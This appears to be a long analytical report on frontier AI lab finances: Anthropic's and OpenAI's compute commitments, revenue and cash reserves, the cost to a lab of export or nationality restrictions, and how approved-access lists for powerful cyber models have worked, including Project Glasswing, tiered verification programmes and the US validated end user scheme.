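Published accounts rarely isolate the cost of one model. The unsigned *Private Company Research Note* puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion, citing leaked internal documents. This is weak evidence, but a figure of that size is plausible. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. Its operating expenses came to $12.65 billion and its revenue to just under $4.6 billion, which left an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

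In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss shrank to $693 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Computing took about 55% of revenue, or roughly $9 billion. If $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, the remaining $6.6 billion or so presumably went mostly to research and training. Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds the total for all computing, so the figure probably includes salaries and other research costs.

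On these numbers, Anthropic spends about $13 billion a year on computing for research. The $10 billion in the example is therefore the right order of magnitude for a year of frontier research, but that covers several models and many failed experiments. One successful model probably costs less to train, though its sales also have to pay for the failures.

The same accounts show that a fixed cost takes up a smaller share of revenue as the customer base grows. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 251% of its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 48%, even though the company was spending far more, and it made its first operating profit, $974 million. Anthropic achieved this by finding many more buyers rather than by making research cheaper, which is the best evidence for the cost argument.

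In the third quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from a profit to a loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) explains that the company blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

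### Buying capacity years ahead

A lab has already paid for training by the time a model goes on sale. Data centres are a second fixed cost, and most of it is still to come. Because they take years to build, labs reserve space in them through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. A lab that signs one risks not finding enough new customers to cover the payments.

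Many of these contracts require payment whether or not the lab uses the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it has to pay the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to fix it. According to the October prospectus, Anthropic had committed to pay these three companies at least $269 billion. A week later the minimum had risen to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), with $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

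Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, roughly 4% of what it owes the three cloud companies. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

These contracts also make losing a customer more expensive. At a 60% margin, losing $1 billion of sales normally costs a lab $600 million, because it saves the $400 million it would have spent serving those customers. But if it has already committed to pay for the chips, it saves almost nothing and loses nearly the full $1 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, finds that Anthropic's committed computing costs did not rise and fall with demand over the past year. This helped while sales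 were growing, but it would hurt just as much if a government suddenly closed part of the market.

For now, losing customers would do less damage than the contracts suggest, because Anthropic is short of capacity. It has been renting expensive short-term computing power, $5.0 billion of it in a single quarter, and could rent less. It could also sell the freed capacity to other customers or give it to its researchers. Anthropic will have less of this flexibility as its long-term capacity arrives and replaces the short-term rentals, as it plans.

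At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that buying too little computing capacity would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). So the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This should protect it against a disappointing year, but may not protect it against a ban on foreign sales if the scenario still assumes a worldwide market. Amodei apparently did not say whether it does.

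### Who builds the data centres?

Anthropic builds very little itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, do the capital spending, along with other landlords and chip suppliers. They can finance it because tenants like Anthropic have promised to pay. Some of the power contracts last 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases.

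Even very rich companies have to raise money for construction on this scale. In October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a share offering to finance its AI plans. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build sites, so capacity could arrive late or not at all if those suppliers can't borrow.

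A restriction that put Anthropic's payments in doubt would therefore worry a long chain of companies that have nothing to do with the restricted model. Amazon and Google have a further stake because they own shares in Anthropic and resell its models.

### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Over six weeks, reports of Anthropic's total commitments differed by almost $400 billion. Before November, journalists added up the contracts themselves, first from a confidential draft and then from the October prospectus, and they differed on what to include. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds later capacity to $417 billion of deals. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) includes contracts still under negotiation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a round total. In November Anthropic published its own total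 and then updated it.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft, Almazora | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom chip leases, xAI and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | October prospectus, Forlini | $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | October draft, Parekh | More cloud companies, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
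| Roughly $800 billion | October prospectus, Mowshowitz | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November, Radar Digital | Purchases and leases, including contracts signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November, EconoTimes | The same, updated |

Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started gives $796 billion, close to the figure of roughly $800 billion. The September figure is lower because the draft described fewer deals.

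The totals also combine firm commitments with ones that could be cancelled or fall through. About 80% of the $518 billion was payable regardless of use. Most of the rest was an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. The $895.4 billion includes $213.8 billion in contracts that one side can still end or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Without those contracts, the total is about $682 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

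How many customers Anthropic needs depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

### How much revenue would cover this?

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its computing bill for the next twelve months. After that, the bill rises to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If computing keeps taking 48% of revenue, as it did in the company's profitable quarter, annual revenue over those years has to average about $244 billion, 3.6 times the current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

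That is more plausible than it sounds. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Four more quarters of 47% growth would bring it above $244 billion a year, though the company expects growth to slow.

So most of the customers Anthropic needs are ones it doesn't have yet, or existing ones who will have to spend much more. If a restriction closed some markets, a company with these commitments would lose more from the growth it was counting on there than from current sales. People who ask whether a lab can afford a restriction tend to look at current sales.

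### OpenAI has less room

Zitron (2026) made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that close to half of that went to Microsoft. Reports of OpenAI's net loss range from $38.5 billion to $60.4 billion, so the operating loss of $20.9 billion is a safer guide to the business.

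In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent about $2.76. Their finances have since diverged. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's quarterly operating loss, against Anthropic's $567 million. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances.

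OpenAI also has more to pay than Anthropic, and has to pay it sooner. Its computing commitments through 2030 total $750 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), while Anthropic's total $451.6 billion over roughly the same period. If both labs lost the same share of their customers because of a rule, OpenAI would probably be hurt much more. Anthropic's accounts are therefore a risky basis for generalising about what frontier labs can afford.

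### Can cash and investors carry the cost?

A lab has to break even eventually, but not every year. With enough cash, it can run at a loss while it waits for a restriction to end or for other customers to arrive.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. By the end of September, its cash, short-term investments and unused credit line came to $146.6 billion. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and existing holders sold only about 2% of the initial offering. Together with a private placement, the sale raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The September funds and the November proceeds add up to roughly $260 billion.

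As a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter rate and that its costs other than computing stay at about $16 billion a year, twice their first-half level. By the end of 2030, it would pay about $520 billion and earn about $288 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $231 billion, which it could cover. If a restriction also cut its revenue by a fifth from the start, the shortfall would be about $289 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money sometime in 2030.

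The calculation is crude because it assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts, and a lab that stopped growing would probably be losing customers to better models. Still, it counts against the strongest version of the cost argument, that a lab with fewer markets soon goes bankrupt, because Anthropic could survive several bad years. A restriction would threaten Anthropic's place at the frontier long before its solvency, since a company spending its savings on old bills can't easily reserve the next generation of data centres.

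Investors could add more money, but what they offer depends on the customers they expect the lab to have. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a restriction made Anthropic miss those targets, it could lose the money when it most needed it. Broadcom is willing to finance up to $42 billion of chip rent at 9% annual compound interest, so each dollar borrowed grows to about $1.54 after five years. The share offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. Outside funding postpones a lab's costs, but the lab still needs revenue from customers to pay them.

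### Prices, governments and the lab's own research

A lab with fewer customers could charge the remaining ones more. If the lab in the example lost a fifth of its sales and no longer had to pay to serve those customers, a price rise of 15% would restore its contribution to fixed costs. If it still had to pay for the idle chips, it would need a rise of 25%. Such increases are possible, but both figures assume that the remaining customers buy no less as a result. That assumption is most plausible when the same rule applies to every leading lab, because a lab restricted alone would be raising prices while its competitors were cutting theirs.

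A government that wants a model kept off the open market could pay part of the lab's computing bill. To cover a tenth of Anthropic's computing payments over the next year, it would have to buy about $11.8 billion of services at a 60% margin or give the company a subsidy of about $7.1 billion. Only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $10 million a year, so this would be an extraordinary contract, though a large state could afford it. But the lab would then depend on the goodwill of one buyer, and Anthropic had already lost the federal government's goodwill once, in February.

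A lab can also get value from a model it never sells by using it to build the next one. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, in which models take over more and more of the research that improves models. The company calls this "closing the loop". Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point, described in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. If so, a restricted model could still justify its cost by making the next one better or cheaper to train.

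This would lower future training costs, but Google and Amazon would still have to be paid in money. It could also make a model's cost harder to recover. If AI speeds up research at every lab, models will overtake one another sooner, and a model that leads for half as long has to earn twice as much per year. A rule like the one of June 2026 would limit even this use, because that rule barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from accessing the models.

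## How much would a lab lose by selling only at home or to allies?

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the company's IPO papers as they stood in late September. The figure comes secondhand from *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a two-sentence item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. This is thin sourcing for such an important number, though a revenue split is hard to misreport.

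The figure's age is a bigger problem. Anthropic earned just under $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. The foreign share could have risen or fallen a lot during that growth, but a third is still the best starting point.

For OpenAI and Google, the useful public numbers are user counts rather than revenue. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app at more than a billion monthly users. Even if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States used ChatGPT each week, about two thirds of its users would be abroad, and the true share is presumably higher. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns roughly half its revenue outside the United States, but most of that is from advertising, so it is weak evidence of who pays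 for Gemini.

A lab's users can be much more international than its revenue because a small share of customers supplies most of the revenue. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer spent about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, so losing one large customer costs as much as losing more than nine thousand small ones. A rule could therefore shut out most of the world's users while the lab kept most of its revenue, provided its large customers were in permitted countries.

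### What did the China ban cost?

Anthropic has already imposed the mildest form of restriction on itself. It did not serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it also stopped selling to companies elsewhere that were majority-owned by entities in China or other countries it does not serve. CEO Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. He was defending the company's record in a dispute with the Pentagon, so he had reason to make the loss look large.

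If the ban cost Anthropic $300 million a year, the loss equalled about 6.5% of its 2025 revenue, a noticeable amount for a company that was spending far more than it earned. Had revenue from those customers grown in step with the rest, it would now be about $4.4 billion a year. But Anthropic could afford the ban because other buyers arrived so quickly that its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was still 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

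The exclusion also fails to keep out everyone it targets. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, Anthropic updated its policy on 12 November 2026 to tie eligibility to where users are and who owns their company. Some users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. According to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*, Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its compliance measures had not always worked, that outsiders had got round its controls, and that it had voluntarily disclosed some violations.

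Anthropic probably still earns some revenue from customers it means to exclude. Sacra reports the company's own estimate that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion. Those violations could be of any kind, and customers from barred countries may account for only a small part of that revenue. If the estimate includes most customers who evade the country restrictions, it is a rough upper limit on what Anthropic would lose by enforcing its present rules perfectly.

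### From an embargo to a nationality rule

Suppose a rule removes a share s of a lab's revenue, and that the lab earns the same margin on every sale. The remaining customers used to supply 1 − s of the money for training and other fixed costs, and now they have to supply all of it. Their contribution therefore has to rise by

s ÷ (1 − s).

A lab that loses a tenth of its revenue would need to earn 11% more from its remaining customers to make up the loss. Losing a third would require 50% more, and losing half would require 100% more. The required increase grows faster than the loss because each excluded customer adds to the shortfall and leaves fewer customers to cover it.

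Applied to Anthropic, the formula gives very different answers for the four kinds of rule that people tend to lump together:

| Who may buy | Share of revenue lost | Rise needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside China and other embargoed countries | Almost none, or at most 5–7% with perfect enforcement | At most 5–8% |
| The United States and its allies | 7–17% | 7–20% |
| The United States only | 33% | 50% |
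| No foreign nationals anywhere | 40% or more | 67% or more |

The range for allies is based on an assumption that they supply between half and four fifths of Anthropic's foreign revenue. The loss depends heavily on which countries count as allies. The Diffusion Rule's eighteen partners, for example, did not include India, Israel, Singapore or Switzerland. If those four were added, a lab would lose less, and the restrictions might not be much worse at keeping models from China's military.

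In the last row, Anthropic loses all its foreign sales under a nationality rule, plus a tenth of its American sales, though the tenth is only a guess. Many American customers employ or serve foreigners. Deloitte, for instance, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees across the world. Under a nationality rule it would have to work out which of them could still use the model, including those in its American offices, and it might decide that the product was no longer worth the trouble. In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so s rose to 100% for two models. No price rise can make up for a loss of that size, because no customers remain.

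All four rows describe rules that cover everything a lab sells. A rule that covered only the newest model would cost the lab less at first, since foreign customers could keep buying the previous one.

### If the lab has spare chips

A lab can get 50% more out of its American customers by selling them more or by charging them more.

A lab with a 60% margin that loses a third of its sales would have to raise prices by 30% to keep the same profit if it can stop paying for the idle chips, and by 50% if it can't. Few labs could raise prices by either amount.

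Selling more is the likelier way to recover the lost revenue. The American business would have to grow by 50% to match the company's old total. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace this would take a little over three months. Sacra estimates slower growth, from an annual rate of $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, at which it would take about six months. A 50% rise looks modest given that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before.

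But this growth would have happened anyway, so the restricted lab doesn't recover the revenue it lost. It reaches each level of revenue a few months later than it would have, but its data centre bills are still due on the original dates. The delay depends heavily on how fast the market is growing. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter, the same loss would set the lab back by more than a year.

The length of the restriction matters for the same reason. A lab can withstand a few months without foreign customers much more easily than a few years. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that controls like those of June could return. Zhou adds that the company thought new controls might last longer or cover other models.

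### If every chip is busy

The arithmetic overstates the loss for a lab that is turning buyers away for lack of computing power, because it assumes that the chips that served a foreign customer stand idle after that customer leaves. An American company can take the foreign customer's place, and the lab then loses only the difference between what the two would pay.

A hypothetical lab sells its whole capacity for $15 billion a quarter, including $5 billion abroad. A rule ends the foreign sales, and American buyers who had been waiting take that capacity at a 10% discount, for $4.5 billion. The lab loses $500 million, or 3.3% of its revenue, compared with 33% in the calculation that assumed spare capacity.

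The lab does worse if it can't limit the discount to the new buyers. Cutting the price for everyone by 10% reduces its revenue by $1.5 billion a quarter. Its serving costs stay the same because it uses its chips as much as before, so at a 60% margin its contribution to fixed costs falls by about 17%, which is still better than losing a third of it.

The reply also requires a queue long enough to fill a third of the lab's capacity at the right hours. Customers in Tokyo and Berlin use chips while most of America is asleep, but American office workers would want the extra capacity in the middle of their own day, when capacity is already scarce. Anthropic could fill the nights with research or batch processing, which it sells at a discount to customers who don't need an immediate answer, but it would earn less from those hours than it does now.

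The pricing of Fable 5 during the June episode supports the reply. Labs often sell their most powerful models at a loss in the first weeks. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* notes that Anthropic was including Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, so the government in effect cut short the subsidy on the company's most expensive model. A lab loses no money in the short run when it loses customers who cost more to serve than they pay, though it accepts such customers because it expects to profit from them later.

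### Which describes late 2026?

Computing power was clearly in short supply. Anthropic told investors that the market for computing power was "intensely competitive", Forlini reports, and that the company was bidding against some of the world's richest technology companies. Three of these, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also its suppliers and could put their own AI products first. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab that runs short can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive computing power elsewhere.

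Expensive short-term rentals made up about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Largely because of these rentals, according to Sacra, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of that bill, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

That is strong evidence that cheap capacity was short, but weaker evidence that customers were waiting for service, because a company can serve everyone if it rents enough expensive chips. Anthropic seems to have had to compete for customers, since it cut prices and gave discounts over the same months, which sellers with long waiting lists rarely do. OpenAI was also cutting its API prices aggressively. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to competition, saying that people disliked several of Anthropic's recent Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is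 seasonal, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

So neither simple story fits, and the truth is probably in between. Suppose Anthropic had lost a third of its revenue, $5.7 billion, in the third quarter:

- If it had been left with idle chips that it still had to pay for, it would have lost the whole $5.7 billion.
- If it had dropped some of its short-term rentals, it would have saved about $2.3 billion at a 60% margin and lost about $3.4 billion.
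- If American buyers had been waiting to take all the freed capacity at a 10% discount, it would have lost about $0.6 billion.

The middle case seems closest to what would have happened. It probably overstates the loss a little, since the rentals cost more than the average chip, but the lab couldn't drop even a short rental immediately. A loss of $3.4 billion a quarter is about $14 billion a year. That is substantial, but Anthropic's savings could comfortably cover it for several years.

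That cushion will shrink as long-term capacity replaces the rentals. Much of the new capacity will come from Anthropic Direct, a set of data centres that partners will run for the company, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five-year leases, according to Forlini. The company sized its future capacity for the growth it expects, presumably including some abroad. If a government closed foreign markets in 2028, the lab might have more new chips than its remaining customers could use. The analyst in Morningstar asked how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was actually under construction and when it would have power. If those projects are delayed, Anthropic will stay short of chips for longer and lose less from a restriction.

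The reply is also stronger for one lab than for the whole industry. If a rule shut only Anthropic out of foreign markets, Anthropic could offer its freed capacity to American companies that now buy from OpenAI or Google. If the rule shut out all three labs, they would compete for the same American buyers, and prices would fall further.

### What a revenue split can't show

Sellers usually record revenue by billing address, which may not be where the model is used. A contract with a multinational's American headquarters can cover offices in thirty countries. American software companies also build Claude into products they sell abroad. If a rule applied to the user's location, Anthropic would lose part of this revenue too, so its exposure is probably greater than a third. Sales through intermediaries make the exposure harder to estimate, and 东方财富网 reports that partners such as Amazon and Google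 brought in about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025.

The foreign share of revenue also depends on where a few large customers hold their accounts. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each. If one of them moved its account from London to New York, the foreign share would drop by several percentage points without any change in who used the model.

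The cost of a restriction in 2028 would depend more on how fast foreign and American sales grow than on how they were split in 2025. ChatGPT's user numbers suggest that most future customers are abroad, although many of them live in countries where companies can't pay American prices. If Anthropic's foreign sales grew by a hypothetical 60% a quarter and its American sales by 40%, the foreign share would rise from a third to 46% within a year. But the foreign share could just as well be falling, since American companies have been quick to hand work to AI agents.

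Customers who are still allowed to buy may also hold back. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients in June, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," and Axios pointed out that businesses were already wary of long contracts with AI labs. Under an allies-only rule, a French company might reasonably wonder how long France would remain eligible. The percentages above don't account for this hesitation. It would matter most under an allies-only rule, because the case for that rule depends on keeping foreign customers, whom a lab selling only at home has already given up.

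### Every country, or most rich ones?

Anthropic became one of the fastest-growing companies in history without selling in China, the world's second-largest economy. OpenAI and Google each passed a billion users without offering ChatGPT or Gemini in mainland China. So Axios was not literally right when it argued in June that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the whole world adopting their best models.

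Anthropic would lose much less by selling only to the United States and its allies than by selling only at home. Its computing commitments require its revenue to average about 3.6 times its third-quarter rate until the end of 2030. If it could sell only to the United States and its allies, it would start from a lower base and the multiple would rise to about four, an increase that one more good quarter could cover. If it could sell only in the United States, the multiple would be 5.4, and Anthropic would have to find all of the extra growth in one country, from companies that OpenAI and Google are also trying to win.

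A frontier lab needs to sell in the United States and probably most other rich countries, but not everywhere. OpenAI may need these markets more than Anthropic does because its finances are weaker. The government's choice of which countries count as allies therefore matters more to the labs than almost any other detail of the rule. Leaving out a small, poor country would barely affect a lab's finances, but an allies-only rule that excluded Japan, Germany and Britain could be close to an American-only one.

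## Can a lab sell its best model only to an approved list?

For about two months from early April 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Since then Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all drawn up approved lists, so there is now some record of how such lists work.

### Project Glasswing

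Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists among its launch partners the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, along with Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, which would be $2 million each if spread evenly over about 50 members.

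Members used the model to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is especially useful because it allows a comparison between Mythos Preview and a model that anyone could buy, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

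Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real but only 62% were serious, so the model often overrated a flaw's severity.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but several maintainers said they were overloaded and some asked Anthropic to slow down. This is a partial defence of the short list, since more users would have found more flaws for the same volunteers to fix. But the model can also write patches, and many members were using it for that.

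On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so it saw a list of 200 as a stopgap.

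### The government's list

Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing, but the Commerce Department approved the 26 June list that let Mythos 5 return after the export order. Many of the approved organisations were Fortune 500 companies, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone who was not approved.

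The government's list covered only American organisations. Anthropic had admitted a foreign water company on 2 June because of the harm an attack on it could do. By the end of the month the company was off the list, although the potential harm had not changed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access.

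### The European Union waits

The European Union had been asking for access since before the export order. In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a week earlier Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

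In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides were discussing how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The American order interrupted the talks in June. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then, ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

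The process took about fifteen weeks, and Anthropic had a newer model by the end. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor the British government's AI testing institute got Mythos 5.1, although the institute was one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. It's hard to tell how much of the delay came from vetting, since negotiation and the export order both took up part of the summer. The Commission is now working with ENISA on its own blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

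### From invitations to applications

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to individual researchers as well as companies, with stricter checks for more powerful abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. By October Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Its Cyber Verification Program now takes applications for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

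| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

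Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies also give a registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs something like a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and has done recent work. Anthropic says it also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

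Anthropic decides on applications for the first two tiers itself, but it reviews every new application for Specialized Access, the top tier, with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

Auditing the use of a hosted model is fairly easy because the model runs on servers the provider can monitor. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can see less of what happens inside customers' offices. Applicants attest to their own security measures, such as staff background checks and phishing-resistant logins. These measures matter because the model has weaker safeguards on approved accounts, which makes those accounts worth stealing.

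OpenAI now calls its access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's help page, individuals can apply only for Blue, and customers need a separate approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model. Customers with Blue got fewer refusals on security work from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but they need Red to get the same from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If other labs do the same, each new generation of models will be closed to some previously approved customers until they pass a stricter check.

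### The validated end user

American export law has had an approved list since 2007. US agencies approve named companies in China or India in advance as "validated end users", and suppliers can then send them specified goods, software or technology without applying for a licence each time. The list of 26 June similarly lifted a licence requirement for named organisations.

The procedure is more formal than anything the labs have. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides within 30 days of receiving a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a company, so any one department can keep it off the list. Removing a company takes only a majority. Lutnick, by contrast, reserved the right to change the Mythos list at any time.

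The committee looks at an applicant's record of civilian use, its compliance with export rules, its ties to other companies and whether it will accept inspections. In China, a validated company may use the goods only for civilian purposes. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations also require record-keeping and periodic reviews.

Inspections were the scheme's early weakness. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had started the scheme without an agreement with China on visiting the approved sites. The report recommended suspending the Chinese part until the two governments had an agreement, which they reached in January 2009. The scheme had only five Chinese members at the time of the audit, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. An AI provider doesn't need a foreign government's permission to read its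 own logs, so it can check on far more customers.

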